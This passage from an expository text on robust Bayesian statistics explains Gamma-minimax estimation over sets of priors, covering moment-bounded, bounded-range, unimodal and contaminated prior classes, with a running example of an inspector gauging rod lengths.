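Few people can state ten moments, so statisticians usually build Γ from simpler statements. Qiu and Luedtke express many of these by choosing several functions of θ and requiring that the average of each under the prior not exceed a chosen constant. Choosing θ² bounds the second moment, and choosing a function that is 1 inside an interval and 0 outside bounds the probability of the interval. Bounding the average of a function by c and the average of its negative by −c fixes the function's average at exactly c. This can express the inspector's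 belief that nine rods in ten lie within a micrometre of nominal.

Other sets restrict the range of θ or the shape of the prior, for example by requiring symmetry or a single peak. Another common approach is to include every prior close to a starting prior. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews several versions. One mixes the starting prior with a small share of other distributions. Another includes all priors within a chosen radius of the starting prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. When there are several parameters, people can often give a distribution for each but cannot say how the parameters depend on one another. Γ can then fix the separate distributions and leave the dependence open.

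In 1994, James Berger listed four requirements for a good class of priors, according to *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998). The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior, and extensible to higher dimensions. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) starts from Berger's view that a good answer should roughly match the Bayes answer under any reasonable prior. On this view, Γ should contain almost all the plausible priors and almost none of the implausible ones.

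These requirements conflict. Pericchi finds that a parametric family, such as normal priors with mean 0 and a standard deviation between ½ and 2, is simple to explain and compute with but may be too narrow. Bounds on the probabilities of intervals are natural to elicit, but they allow "very wild priors" and make little sense in higher dimensions unless the statistician also restricts the shape of the priors, which makes the calculations harder. Requiring the prior density to lie between a lower and an upper curve is convenient for computation, but the curves can be very difficult to choose.

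The inspector's gauge problem shows how much an unrealistic prior can matter. The worst prior that fits the records is the one behind Kudo's total. It puts probability 0.9 on exactly one micrometre and 0.1 on exactly two, a distribution no machine would produce. Under this prior, the mean of θ² is 1.3, and the best rule that multiplies the reading by a constant is 0.57x, with a Bayes risk of 0.57.

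Suppose the inspector also believes that the prior is symmetric, with a density that never increases away from zero. Any such prior is a mixture of uniform distributions centred on zero. The worst mixture that fits the records has weight 0.8 on the uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and weight 0.2 on the one from −2 to 2. The average of θ² falls to 0.53, the best multiple to 0.35x and its worst-case Bayes risk to 0.35. Most inspectors would readily accept this assumption about shape, yet it reduces the risk by almost two fifths.

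Whether each prior in Γ has to be plausible depends on what the set is for. Pericchi distinguishes sets in which every prior is a sensible belief from sets that only have to make sense as a whole, as "a reasonable class of priors". An example of the second kind, for a normal mean θ, is the set of all double exponential distributions (sharply peaked, with tails that fall off exponentially) with one fixed width and any centre. No inspector would believe the prior centred on a metre, but together the priors express ignorance about the location of θ and still give useful bounds on the posterior mean.

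However, this set gives Γ-minimax estimation no advantage over ordinary minimax estimation. The opponent can mix the priors by drawing the centre from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily large variance. Even an inspector who knew how far θ lies from the centre would then face the same ever-wider normal priors that showed the plain reading x to be minimax, so x is Γ-minimax here too. The set is therefore as demanding as the set of all priors, even though its priors all have the same shape and width.

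### Sets that are too small or too large

If Γ is too small, the guarantee may be false. For example, the inspector with four rods who sets v = 1/36 uses the estimator (x + 4)/12. Its Bayes risk is 1/144 + 5s/12, where s is the actual variance across lots. If s is 1/12, the risk is 0.042, which is more than double the guaranteed 0.0185 and 50% more than the minimax estimator's 0.028. In the extreme case, where every lot is either all long or all short, the risk is 0.111, six times the guaranteed value.

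A modest mistake does much less harm. The same estimator still beats the minimax estimator as long as s is below 1/20, so the actual standard deviation can be about a third larger than the inspector assumed before using the records becomes worse than ignoring them.

If the set is too large, the guarantee holds, but the prior knowledge stops affecting the estimate. An inspector who cautiously sets v = 1/12 when the variance is really 1/100 gets the same estimates as someone who kept no records, with a risk of 0.028 instead of the 0.0086 that the tighter bound would have given. In this problem, too large a set can raise the risk only as far as the minimax risk, while too small a set can raise it to several times that level, so if the bound is in doubt, it seems better to choose a larger one.

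The problem is worse in some economic models, where even unlimited data can only narrow a parameter to a range. To address this, Giacomini and Kitagawa proposed allowing every prior within that range. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) object that this set is huge and may include unrealistic priors, such as one that assigns probability one to an extreme scenario. They suggest keeping only the priors near a benchmark.

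An unrealistic prior does no harm to a Γ-minimax estimator unless it raises the worst case. In the lot problem, the prior under which every lot is all long or all short is absurd, but adding it to a set that already contains the uniform prior does not change the estimator. In the gauge problem, the prior with spikes at one and two micrometres determines the estimator. One can test a set of priors by finding the least favourable one and asking whether anyone could believe it. If not, the set needs another restriction.

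## Priors with known mean and variance

The least favourable prior is more believable when the workshop's records give the mean and variance of the departures instead of the probabilities of intervals. It is then a normal distribution, and the Γ-minimax estimator is a linear function of the observation.

### The linear estimator

Suppose the reading x is normal with mean θ and variance σ², and Γ contains every prior with mean μ and variance τ². These priors can be skewed, have several peaks or put all their probability on two points. Take an estimator that starts from μ and moves a fixed fraction B of the way towards the reading:

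δ(x) = μ + B(x − μ).

The same algebra as for the rule cx, with distances measured from μ instead of zero, gives the risk

R(θ,δ) = B²σ² + (1 − B)²(θ − μ)².

The average of (θ − μ)² is τ² under every prior in Γ, so the Bayes risk is also the same under all of them:

r(π,δ) = B²σ² + (1 − B)²τ².

It is smallest at B = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where it equals τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

This calculation compares only linear estimators. But Γ contains the normal prior with mean μ and variance τ², and completing the square shows that the posterior mean under this prior is μ + B(x − μ), with the same B. The estimator is therefore Bayes for a prior in Γ, and no other prior in Γ gives it a higher Bayes risk. By the verification rule for saddle points, it is Γ-minimax among all estimators.

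With μ = 0 and σ² = τ² = 1, the estimator is x/2 and the Γ-minimax risk is 0.5. This is the Bayes estimator for a normal prior, and its average error is the same for every prior with that mean and variance.

Knowing the shape of the prior can still help. If half the rods are one micrometre too long and half are one micrometre too short, the Bayes estimator is tanh(x) and its Bayes risk is 0.45. The gain is much larger if 99% of the rods are exactly nominal and the rest are ten micrometres too long or too short, equally often. Both priors have mean 0 and variance 1, so x/2 has a Bayes risk of 0.5 under each. An inspector who knew the second prior would guess 0 for any reading within about 5.5 of nominal and ±10 beyond that, and would almost never be wrong.

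Statisticians had used this linear estimator without any worst-case argument. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979) recount in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* that actuaries have made such linear predictions since 1920 under the name of credibility theory, and that J. A. Hartigan built a general linear Bayes method from means and variances in 1969. Hartigan's method finds the best linear estimator for any prior with the given moments. The Γ-minimax result adds that every other estimator, linear or not, has a higher Bayes risk under the normal prior in Γ.

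### When the variance is uncertain

Suppose the inspector knows only that the variance is at most τ². The Bayes risk of the linear estimator under a prior with variance s is B²σ² + (1 − B)²s. This increases with s, so the worst priors have s = τ². The normal prior with variance τ² still belongs to Γ, so the estimator and its guaranteed risk are the same as when the variance is known exactly. As τ² grows, the guaranteed risk rises towards σ², the risk of the plain reading, but never reaches it.

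The guarantee fails if the actual variance of θ exceeds the bound τ². With σ² = τ² = 1 and an actual variance of 4, the Bayes risk of x/2 is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, compared with 1 for x alone. The linear estimator beats x as long as the actual variance is below σ² + 2τ². An error in the assumed mean μ has a similar effect, because the risk depends on the average of (θ − μ)². If the rods are 2 micrometres too long on average, with variance 1, the average of (θ − μ)² is 1 + 2² = 5 and the Bayes risk of x/2 is 1.5.

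The table gives Bayes risks for σ² = 1 and a correct mean of 0.

| Assumed bound on the variance | Estimator | Guaranteed risk | Actual variance 0.25 | Actual variance 1 | Actual variance 4 | Actual variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | x/5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 | 5.80 |
| 1 | x/2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 4x/5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| none | x | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

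If the actual variance is 1, a bound four times too small and a bound four times too large both give a risk of 0.68. A sixteenfold error gives a risk of 2.60 when the bound is 0.25 and the variance is 4, but only 0.65 when the bound is 4 and the variance is 0.25, which is still lower than the risk of using the plain reading.

### Counts, proportions and other data

The proof used two facts about normal data. First, the risk of a linear estimator is a quadratic function of θ, so its average over a prior depends only on the prior's mean and variance. Second, Γ contains a prior whose Bayes estimator is linear.

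Both facts hold for several other kinds of data, whose distributions belong to the exponential families. Densities in these families combine θ and the observation z only through a factor exp(q(θ)z), for some function q. Each family has conjugate priors, which have the same form as the likelihood, so the posterior has that form too. Diaconis and Ylvisaker show that, under mild conditions, the usual conjugate priors give a posterior mean that is linear in the data. For continuous data and many kinds of counts, they are the only priors that do.

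Jackson, O'Donovan, Zimmer and Deely carried the Γ-minimax result over to exponential families in their 1970 paper. The general formula appears in the work of Boratyńska, in *Gamma-minimax prediction in exponential families with quadratic variance function*, which covers families where the variance of one observation is v₁θ² + v₂θ + v₃, with θ the mean of the observation. Normal, Poisson, gamma and binomial data all qualify. Let V be the average of this variance over the prior and x̄ the mean of n observations. The estimator is

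μ + B(x̄ − μ), with B = nτ²/(nτ² + V),

and its Bayes risk is τ²V/(nτ² + V). This is the normal result with σ² replaced by V/n.

For example, suppose the number of scratches on a rod follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, and θ varies between batches with mean 2 and variance 1. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so V = 2. For one rod with x scratches, B = 1/3 and the estimator is (x + 4)/3. Its Bayes risk is 2/3 under every prior with these two moments, compared with 2 for the raw count.

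The formula also shows why a bound on the variance stopped mattering in the problem of the four rods but always matters for the gauge. The coefficient of θ² in the risk of a linear estimator is B²v₁/n + (1 − B)². For normal and Poisson data v₁ is 0, and for gamma data it is positive, so a more spread-out prior always raises the Bayes risk. For a yes-or-no measurement the variance is θ − θ², so v₁ is −1. Proportions near 0 or 1 are easier to estimate, and when the prior is spread out enough, this outweighs the error from pulling the estimate towards the mean.

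### Bounds on both moments

The inspector may be unsure of the mean as well. In *Gamma-minimax estimators in the exponential family*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (1991) solve the problem for all priors whose first two moments, the averages of θ and θ², lie within given bounds. They show that the game always has a value and that a linear Γ-minimax estimator exists. If both bounds affect the answer, there is a least favourable prior in the Pearson system of distributions, which includes the normal, gamma and beta.

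In the scratch problem, suppose the inspector knows only that the mean of θ is between 1 and 2.5 and that the average of θ² is at most 8. The opponent would like a high mean, because larger Poisson counts vary more, but also a large variance, and the cap on θ² forces a trade-off between the two. For each possible pair of moments, the best estimator's Bayes risk is τ²μ/(τ² + μ), which is largest at mean 2 and variance 4. The corresponding estimator is (2x + 2)/3. Its risk is

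R(θ,δ) = 4θ/9 + (2 − θ)²/9 = (θ² + 4)/9.

The terms in θ cancel, so the estimator's Bayes risk is at most (8 + 4)/9 = 4/3 for every prior in Γ. The estimator is Bayes for the exponential distribution with mean 2, which belongs to Γ and gives a risk of exactly 4/3, so the estimator is Γ-minimax.

Boratyńska considers an inspector who wants to predict the number of scratches on the next rod instead of estimating θ. The best prediction here differs from the best estimate, although the two are equal for a single prior. The random variation in the next count grows with θ, so a high mean now helps the opponent more. The least favourable mean rises from 2 to about 2.4, and the prediction after x scratches is roughly 1.2 + 0.49x. After a rod with six scratches, the inspector would estimate θ at 4.7 but predict 4.2 scratches on the next rod. The two rules agree when the inspector knows the mean exactly.

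The two machines from earlier, which cut rods 1 micrometre too long or too short on average, are another case of an uncertain mean. If the inspector knows that each machine's departures have variance 1 but not that they are normal, the average of θ² is still 2 for both, so 2x/3 has a Bayes risk of 2/3 whichever machine cut the rod. It is also the Bayes estimator for the normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, which is an equal mixture of two mirror-image priors with means +1 and −1, each with variance 1. So 2x/3, which came within 0.005 of the optimum for normal departures, is exactly optimal when their shape is unknown.

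### The least favourable prior as a maximum of entropy

Grünwald and Dawid connect such results to the maximum entropy principle, which in its usual form selects the distribution in a set with the largest Shannon entropy (the average of −log p, where p is the distribution's probability or density). They replace Shannon entropy with a generalised entropy, the smallest expected loss a decision maker can achieve when the distribution is known.

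The loss therefore determines the entropy. If a forecaster announces a density q and the loss is −log q(θ), the best choice is the true density, and the generalised entropy is Shannon's. If the forecaster announces a number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean, and the generalised entropy is the variance. In estimation, the decision is an estimator δ and the loss is its risk R(θ,δ), so the entropy of a prior is the Bayes risk of its Bayes estimator. The least favourable prior is by definition the one that maximises this entropy.

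Grünwald and Dawid generalise the argument for the linear estimator to sets of priors that fix the averages of chosen functions of θ. Suppose a decision is Bayes for some prior in Γ, and its loss is a constant plus multiples of the chosen functions. Then its expected loss is the same under every prior in Γ, so the decision is Γ-minimax and the prior has the largest generalised entropy. For the gauge, the chosen functions are θ and θ², and the risk of a linear estimator is a constant plus multiples of these.

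The forecaster's problem has a similar solution. If Γ contains every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the forecaster should announce the standard normal density, because its loss is ½log(2π) + θ²/2, which averages 1.42 under every distribution in Γ. This is the result that the normal distribution has the largest Shannon entropy for a given variance. Grünwald and Dawid trace its game-theoretic interpretation to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

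The normal distribution is least favourable for both the forecaster and the inspector, but different priors often maximise Shannon entropy and the entropy that fits squared error. In the lot problem with 25 sampled rods, the inspector knows only that the average proportion of defective rods is ½. The uniform prior has the largest Shannon entropy, and its Bayes estimator has a worst-case Bayes risk of 0.0086. The entropy that fits squared error leads to a beta prior with both parameters equal to 2.5, which reduces the worst-case risk by about a fifth, to 0.0069.

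Grünwald and Dawid recommend neither maximum entropy nor Γ-minimax. They point out that maximum entropy and their generalised version of it are both incompatible with Bayesian updating.

### Confidence intervals for many problems at once

An inspector with readings from many rods can estimate the prior's moments from those readings. If the departures average zero, the average squared reading estimates τ² + σ², and subtracting the known gauge variance σ² gives an estimate of τ². Economists do the same with noisy estimates of the effects of many teachers, schools or neighbourhoods, and then pull each estimate towards a common value.

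The theorem's guarantee applies to the estimates, whose average error depends only on the prior's mean and variance, but not to the usual confidence intervals. If the prior is normal, the posterior variance is Bσ², so the 95% interval is Bx ± 1.96√B·σ. In the workshop example this is x/2 ± 1.39, compared with x ± 1.96 for the plain reading. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2022) shows that such intervals can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time if the prior is not normal.

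In the worst case, a nominal 95% interval covers only 74% of the true values. This happens as B approaches 0, when the noise is much larger than the differences between units. The estimate then barely moves from the centre, and the interval is roughly the centre plus or minus 1.96τ. By Chebyshev's inequality, a distribution can have up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of its probability at least 1.96 standard deviations from its mean. A distribution reaches this limit when 74% of the units are at the centre and 13% are 1.96 standard deviations away on each side. Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the loss of coverage is below five percentage points if B is at least 0.3.

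Armstrong and colleagues' robust interval keeps the centre Bx but has a different width. For any given width, they calculate the chance that the interval misses θ. Among priors with the estimated second moment, they then find the one that maximises the average chance of a miss, and they widen the interval until this worst case is 5%. In the workshop, with σ² = τ² = 1, the interval is about x/2 ± 1.63, wider than the normal-theory interval but 17% shorter than the one around the plain reading. They describe the interval as robust to the choice of prior "in the unconditional gamma-minimax sense".

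In practice they also estimate the fourth moment, which rules out priors with very rare, very large effects and so allows a shorter interval. If the effects are normal and B is at least 0.1, the robust intervals are at most 11.4% longer than the normal-theory ones.

The 95% coverage is an average over units, as the Bayes risk is. In the workshop, the robust interval covers the true departure less than 95% of the time for rods more than about 1.6 micrometres from nominal, and only 60% of the time for a rod that is off by 3 micrometres. Similarly, x/2 has a higher risk than x for rods more than about 1.73 micrometres from nominal. Armstrong and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts this trade-off for the estimates should accept it for the intervals, since no interval with guaranteed coverage for every unit can be much shorter than the usual one.

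They tested the method on simulated data with six prior shapes and four signal-to-noise ratios. With normal errors and 100 units, the lowest average coverage was about 92% for the robust intervals and 79% for the normal-theory ones. With skewed errors and only ten observations per unit, the robust intervals' coverage fell to 88%, because the unit-level estimates were far from normal. In data on how US neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were 12–25% as long as the unshrunk ones, depending on the specification.

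The guarantee holds only as the number of units grows, because the method treats the estimated moments as exact. The basic version also assumes the spread of the true effects does not depend on how precisely each one is measured. This could fail if, for example, small schools have both noisier estimates and more variable quality. Armstrong and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by estimating the moments separately for units with similar precision.

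## Priors with a known range or shape

An inspector may know the limits of the rods' deviations from nominal but not their average. Suppose a gate on the production line rejects every rod more than m micrometres from nominal, and nobody has recorded how the remaining rods vary. Γ is then the set of all priors on the interval from −m to m. The gauge error still has variance 1, so m is also the half-width of the interval in standard errors.

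Every prior in this set has an average θ² of at most m², so the best linear estimator is m²x/(1 + m²), and its risk is at most m²/(1 + m²) for every prior in the set. It would be the best of all estimators if Γ contained a normal prior with variance m², but no normal prior is confined to a bounded interval, so a nonlinear estimator can do better.

### Any prior on the interval

The prior with the largest average θ² puts half its probability on each end. After a reading x, the odds of +m against −m are exp(2mx) to 1, and the posterior mean is

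δ(x) = m·tanh(mx).

This estimator satisfies the saddle-point condition if its risk R(θ,δ) is highest at the two ends of the interval. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that it is the unique minimax estimator when the interval is about two standard deviations wide. Dou and van Eeden (2009), in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean*, give m ≈ 1.0567 as the limit, where the risk at zero equals the risk at the ends.

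For m = 1 the estimator is tanh(x). Its risk is 0.39 at zero, and its maximum risk, 0.45, is at the ends of the range. The best linear estimator, x/2, has a maximum risk of 0.5.

At m = 2 the two-point prior is far from the worst case. Its estimator, 2·tanh(2x), is nearly always close to +2 or −2. The risk is about 0.27 at the ends but 2.5 for a rod of exactly nominal length, where the plain reading has a risk of 1. The opponent can raise the risk by moving probability to the centre. Casella and Strawderman therefore also studied priors with probability α at zero and the rest split equally between the ends, and found that a suitable α gives a minimax estimator for m from 1.4 to 1.6. At m = 1.5 the right α is about 0.34 and the worst-case risk is 0.58, compared with 0.69 for the best linear estimator.

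No closed-form solution is known for wider intervals, but the least favourable prior is unique and puts all its probability on finitely many points, as Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026) recall in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*. The minimax estimator has the same risk at all of these points, because if one had a higher risk than another, the opponent would shift probability towards it.

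Barletta and Dytso (2026), in *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*, show that the number of points is at least √(1 + m²/π²), which makes at least 32 points for m = 100. In the limit it grows faster than m itself, and no single point has a probability above about 3.9/m. The points together approach a smooth curve, with density

(1/m)·cos²(πθ/2m),

which is highest at zero and falls to nothing at the ends. The prior that began with all its probability at the ends finishes with almost none there. On a wide interval, rods near a limit are the easier ones, because the inspector can correct any reading that falls beyond it.

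Barletta and Dytso show that the Bayes risk of the cosine-squared prior is at least m²/(m² + π²), so no estimator can have a worst-case risk below this bound. For m = 10 the bound is 0.91, so a known limit ten standard errors away can reduce the worst-case risk by at most 9%.

All these estimators depend on the limit being right. The guess tanh(x) never exceeds 1, so if the gate lets through a rod 3 micrometres too long, the squared error is at least 4 for any gauge reading. The risk of x/2 for the same rod is 2.5.

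### Priors with a single peak

Few production processes make half their rods exactly one micrometre too long and half exactly one micrometre too short, so a more believable Γ contains only the priors on [−m, m] that are symmetric about zero and have a density that never increases with distance from zero.

Any such prior is a mixture of uniform distributions, because one can build its density by stacking flat slabs centred on zero, with the widest at the bottom and the narrowest at the top. No mixture is worse for an estimator than the worst of its parts, so for any estimator,

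max over π in Γ of r(π,δ) = max over z between 0 and m of r(U_z, δ),

where U_z is the uniform distribution on [−z, z] and U₀ puts everything at zero. The opponent's choice of a whole density reduces to the choice of one number.

The average of θ² under U_z is z²/3, which is largest at z = m. The best linear estimator cx is therefore the one for a bound of m²/3 on the variance, which gives

c = m²/(m² + 3), with worst-case Bayes risk m²/(m² + 3).

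At m = 1 the estimator is x/4 and its guaranteed risk is 0.25. Without the shape assumption, the guaranteed risk was 0.5 for the best linear estimator and 0.45 for the best estimator of any kind. Ruling out the two-point prior and others like it therefore cuts the guaranteed risk by almost half. After a reading of 2, the estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.5.

The best estimator over all rules is also available when the interval is short. Olman and Shmundak proved in 1985 that the uniform prior on the whole range is then least favourable, as Eichenauer-Herrmann (1990), in *A gamma-minimax result for the class of symmetric and unimodal priors*, reports while extending the result beyond normal data. The Γ-minimax estimator is the posterior mean under that prior. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability, Dou and van Eeden write it as

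δ(x) = x − [φ(m − x) − φ(m + x)] / [Φ(m − x) − Φ(−m − x)].

For m = 1, the risk of this estimator rises steadily from the centre of the interval to its ends. Its average over [−z, z] is therefore largest when z = m, so the uniform prior on the whole range is the worst in Γ, which confirms the saddle point. The Bayes risk is 0.249, so the exact solution improves on x/4 by less than half a percent. *On the estimation of a restricted normal mean* (1987) shows that, for any m, the same estimator has a lower risk than the observation x itself at every θ in the interval.

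On a wide interval the uniform prior is no longer the worst, because the known limits reduce the average risk near the ends and a prior concentrated in the middle gives a higher average risk. The cosine-squared prior is symmetric with a single peak, so it also belongs to the smaller Γ, and the lower bound m²/(m² + π²) applies to both sets. As the interval grows, the two guarantees therefore converge and the assumption about shape helps less.

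| m | Any prior: best linear estimator | Any prior: best estimator | Single-peaked priors: best linear estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.90 | about 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 or more | 0.97 |

The third column combines Dou and van Eeden's comparisons for m up to 1.5, a numerical solution by Montiel Olea and Zubova for m = 3, and the cosine-squared bound for m = 10.

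An inspector may believe that the prior has a single peak at the nominal length but not that it is symmetric. *Gamma-minimax results for the class of unimodal priors* (1994) treats priors with a fixed peak, which are mixtures of uniform distributions, each running from the peak to a point on one side of it. If the peak is in the middle of the interval, dropping symmetry does not change the worst case for the estimators above. They have the same risk at θ and −θ, so the uniform distribution on [0, z] gives them the same Bayes risk as the one on [−z, z].

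The estimator x/4 can do worse than x/2 and tanh(x) when the assumption is false. If half the rods are one micrometre too long and half are one micrometre too short, its Bayes risk is 0.625, which is higher than theirs but still lower than that of the plain reading.

### How much linear estimators lose

Linear estimators are easy to compute and explain, so it matters how much risk they add. Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon (1990) proved in *Minimax Risk Over Hyperrectangles, and Implications* that, for the set of all priors on [−m, m], the best linear estimator's worst-case risk is at most 25% above the lowest possible, whatever the value of m. The gap is small when m is tiny, because guessing close to zero is nearly optimal, and when m is huge, because using the observation unchanged is nearly optimal.

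The actual gap comes close to this limit. In Montiel Olea and Zubova's calculations for m between 1 and 4, the improvement over the linear rule ranged from about 6% to almost 18% and was largest at m = 1.6. Part of the improvement comes from keeping the linear rule's guesses within the known range. At m = 1, the estimator x/2 guesses outside [−1, 1] whenever the reading is beyond ±2. Replacing these guesses with the nearest endpoint lowers the risk for every rod and cuts the worst-case risk from 0.50 to 0.48, which is about two fifths of the possible gain. *A note on the bounded normal mean problem* makes the same point for the linear minimax estimator in general.

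Montiel Olea and Zubova apply the bounded mean to estimates of how national output responds to, say, a tax change. Economists commonly use either a vector autoregression, which is less noisy but may be biased, or a local projection, which is nearly unbiased but noisier. The difference between the two estimates, divided by its standard error, is a measurement of the bias with variance 1. A limit on how wrong the vector autoregression can be puts the bias in an interval [−m, m]. The economist estimates the bias and subtracts it from the vector autoregression's estimate.

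They re-estimated responses from four published studies, allowing the model's error to account for at most 1% of the residual variance. With samples of 230 to 270 observations, m is about 1.5 or 1.6, where nonlinear estimation helps most, but the practical difference was modest. The linear rule puts about 70% of the weight on the unbiased estimate, and the approximately minimax estimates were also very close to it.

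For symmetric single-peaked priors, the linear rule, here m²x/(m² + 3), comes even closer to the optimum. Vidakovic's doctoral thesis, *A study of the properties of computationally simple rules in estimation problems*, proved that its worst-case Bayes risk is at most 7.3% above the optimum on every bounded interval. Most of the 25% penalty in the larger set comes from priors that concentrate probability on a few separated points.

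The thesis also covers several unknown means at once, for example the departures of p rods from one batch. Suppose each departure has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ, the same τ for the whole batch, but τ varies between batches according to a distribution that the inspector knows only to lie in some set G. The best linear estimator depends only on the average of τ, and its worst-case Bayes risk per rod is the largest value over G of

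E[τ] / (1 + E[τ]).

If someone told the inspector τ for each batch, the best achievable risk would be the average of τ/(1 + τ). Extra information cannot hurt, so the largest value over G of

E[τ/(1 + τ)]

is a lower bound on the Γ-minimax risk per rod. If the two quantities are close, no estimator can do much better than the linear one. For example, if τ is 0.5 for half the batches and 1.5 for the other half, the two are 0.5 and 0.467, and the linear rule is at most 7.1% worse than the best. The number of rods does not enter, so the same bound holds for a batch of three or three thousand. In later work, Vidakovic, in *Linear Versus Nonlinear Rules for Mixture Normal Priors*, showed that this independence from dimension disappears when the covariance matrices are not multiples of the identity.

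The bound is not very informative if τ is usually zero and occasionally very large. With τ = 100 for one batch in a hundred and 0 for the rest, the two quantities are 0.5 and 0.01. This reflects a weakness of linear rules. Donoho and colleagues extend the 25% result to many means restricted to boxes, ellipsoids and similar sets, but they show that for some other sets, nonlinear estimators can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

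Sets that allow a few large means among many small ones are of this kind. Suppose an inspector measures 1,000 rods once each and knows that their absolute departures add up to at most 10 micrometres, all of which could belong to one rod. The best linear rule multiplies every reading by 1/11, and its total squared error can average 91. Another rule reports zero for any reading below 3.7 micrometres in size and leaves the other readings unchanged. Its total squared error averages at most about 28, because it removes the noise from nearly all the unaffected rods without shrinking a large departure, which no single multiplier can do.

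### Removing noise from signals

A wavelet transform turns the samples of a recorded signal, such as sound or a seismic trace, into coefficients that each measure how the signal changes at a particular place and scale. Independent normal noise in the samples becomes independent normal noise of the same variance in the coefficients. Most coefficients of a typical clean signal are close to zero, and a few are large. Wavelet shrinkage pulls the noisy coefficients towards zero and then reverses the transform.

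*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* treats each wavelet coefficient as a bounded normal mean. A limit on the signal's energy (roughly, its total squared size) implies that each true coefficient θ lies in some interval [−m, m]. Γ contains the priors that put a fixed probability ε on zero and spread the remaining 1 − ε in any way over the rest of the interval.

For m up to a threshold m*, the least favourable prior puts the remaining probability on the two ends in equal parts. The Γ-minimax estimate from a noisy coefficient d, with noise variance 1, is the posterior mean under this three-point prior:

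δ(d) = m·sinh(md) / [cosh(md) + (ε/(1 − ε))·exp(m²/2)].

With ε = 0, the estimator is m·tanh(md) again. With ε = 0.9 and m = 2.5, it turns coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0.07, 0.66, 2.04 and 2.45, so it shrinks small coefficients almost to zero and keeps most of the size of large ones. Its worst-case Bayes risk is 0.29, compared with 0.38 for the best linear rule over the same Γ.

The lump at zero lengthens the interval over which the formula is valid. The threshold m* is 1.06 for ε = 0, 2.28 for ε = 0.5, 2.70 for ε = 0.9 and 3.10 for ε = 0.99. When ε is small, the three-point prior stops being the worst again because the estimator does too badly near zero. When ε is large, it stops being the worst because a coefficient of 3 or more, at the ends of the interval, is easy to tell from noise, so a slightly smaller one becomes the worse case. A second version of the model gives the unknown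 noise variance an exponential prior. Its thresholds are lower for ε up to 0.95, starting at 0.82 for ε = 0.

The simulations compared the three-point rule's average squared error with that of eight established methods, using nine standard test signals of 1,024 samples, each with 100 sets of added noise. When the signal was weak (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/5), the three-point rule did about as well as the others and better on some signals, mainly smooth ones, but less well on signals with abrupt features. In most cases, a competing Bayesian method called BAMS matched or beat the other methods that adjust the shrinkage by scale. When the signal was strong (a ratio of 3), the three-point rule was ahead on only three signals. This fits the theory, since a strong signal means a large m, for which three points are too few.

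Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence for the Γ-minimax rule. Simulations on the same kind of test signals guided the choice of the constants that set ε at each scale, which probably favours the new method. The choice of m is a bigger problem. At the finest scale, the recipe sets m to about 1.4 times the largest noisy sample when the noise variance is 1, and it increases m at coarser scales. Among 1,024 samples, noise alone usually produces a value above 3, so m is above 4 at every scale. The highest threshold that the paper tabulates is 3.25, for the second version. The simulated rules therefore seem to lie outside the range in which the theorem makes them Γ-minimax, even for weak signals. Their good results show that the formula is a sensible way to shrink coefficients, but probably have little to do with the worst-case guarantee.

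## Priors close to one chosen prior

An inspector with years of records may be able to name a single prior without fully trusting it. Suppose the records suggest that departures follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call this prior π₀. Its Bayes estimator is x/2. A natural Γ contains π₀ and every prior close to it, but "close" has at least two meanings. The prior π₀ may be right for most rods and badly wrong for a few, or it may be slightly wrong for all of them. The estimators that guard against these two errors are quite different.

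### Letting a few rods be anything

Suppose a few rods in the bin came from another supplier, and nobody knows how that supplier's machines behave. The contamination class describes this doubt. The inspector picks a share ε between 0 and 1, and Γ contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εH,

where H is any distribution at all. With ε = 0.1, nine rods in ten follow the records and the tenth can be anything.

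As with the two machines, the Bayes risk splits in the same proportions:

r(π,δ) = (1 − ε)·r(π₀,δ) + ε·r(H,δ).

The opponent controls only H. Its worst choice puts all the probability where R(θ,δ) is largest, or as near to that as possible, so

sup over π in Γ of r(π,δ) = (1 − ε)·r(π₀,δ) + ε·sup over θ of R(θ,δ).

An estimator's worst case therefore depends on only two numbers, its Bayes risk under the chosen prior and its maximum risk.

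For x/2 the Bayes risk under π₀ is 0.5 and the maximum risk is infinite, so its worst case is infinite for every ε above 0. Every other rule cx also has an infinite worst case, except the plain reading x, whose worst case is 1. Linear estimators were optimal or nearly so for most of the sets in the last two sections, but here x is the only usable one. x/2 can also do badly under a plausible prior. If one rod in ten comes from a machine that cuts 10 micrometres too long, with variance 1 around that value, the average of θ² is 11 and the Bayes risk of x/2 is (1 + 11)/4 = 3.

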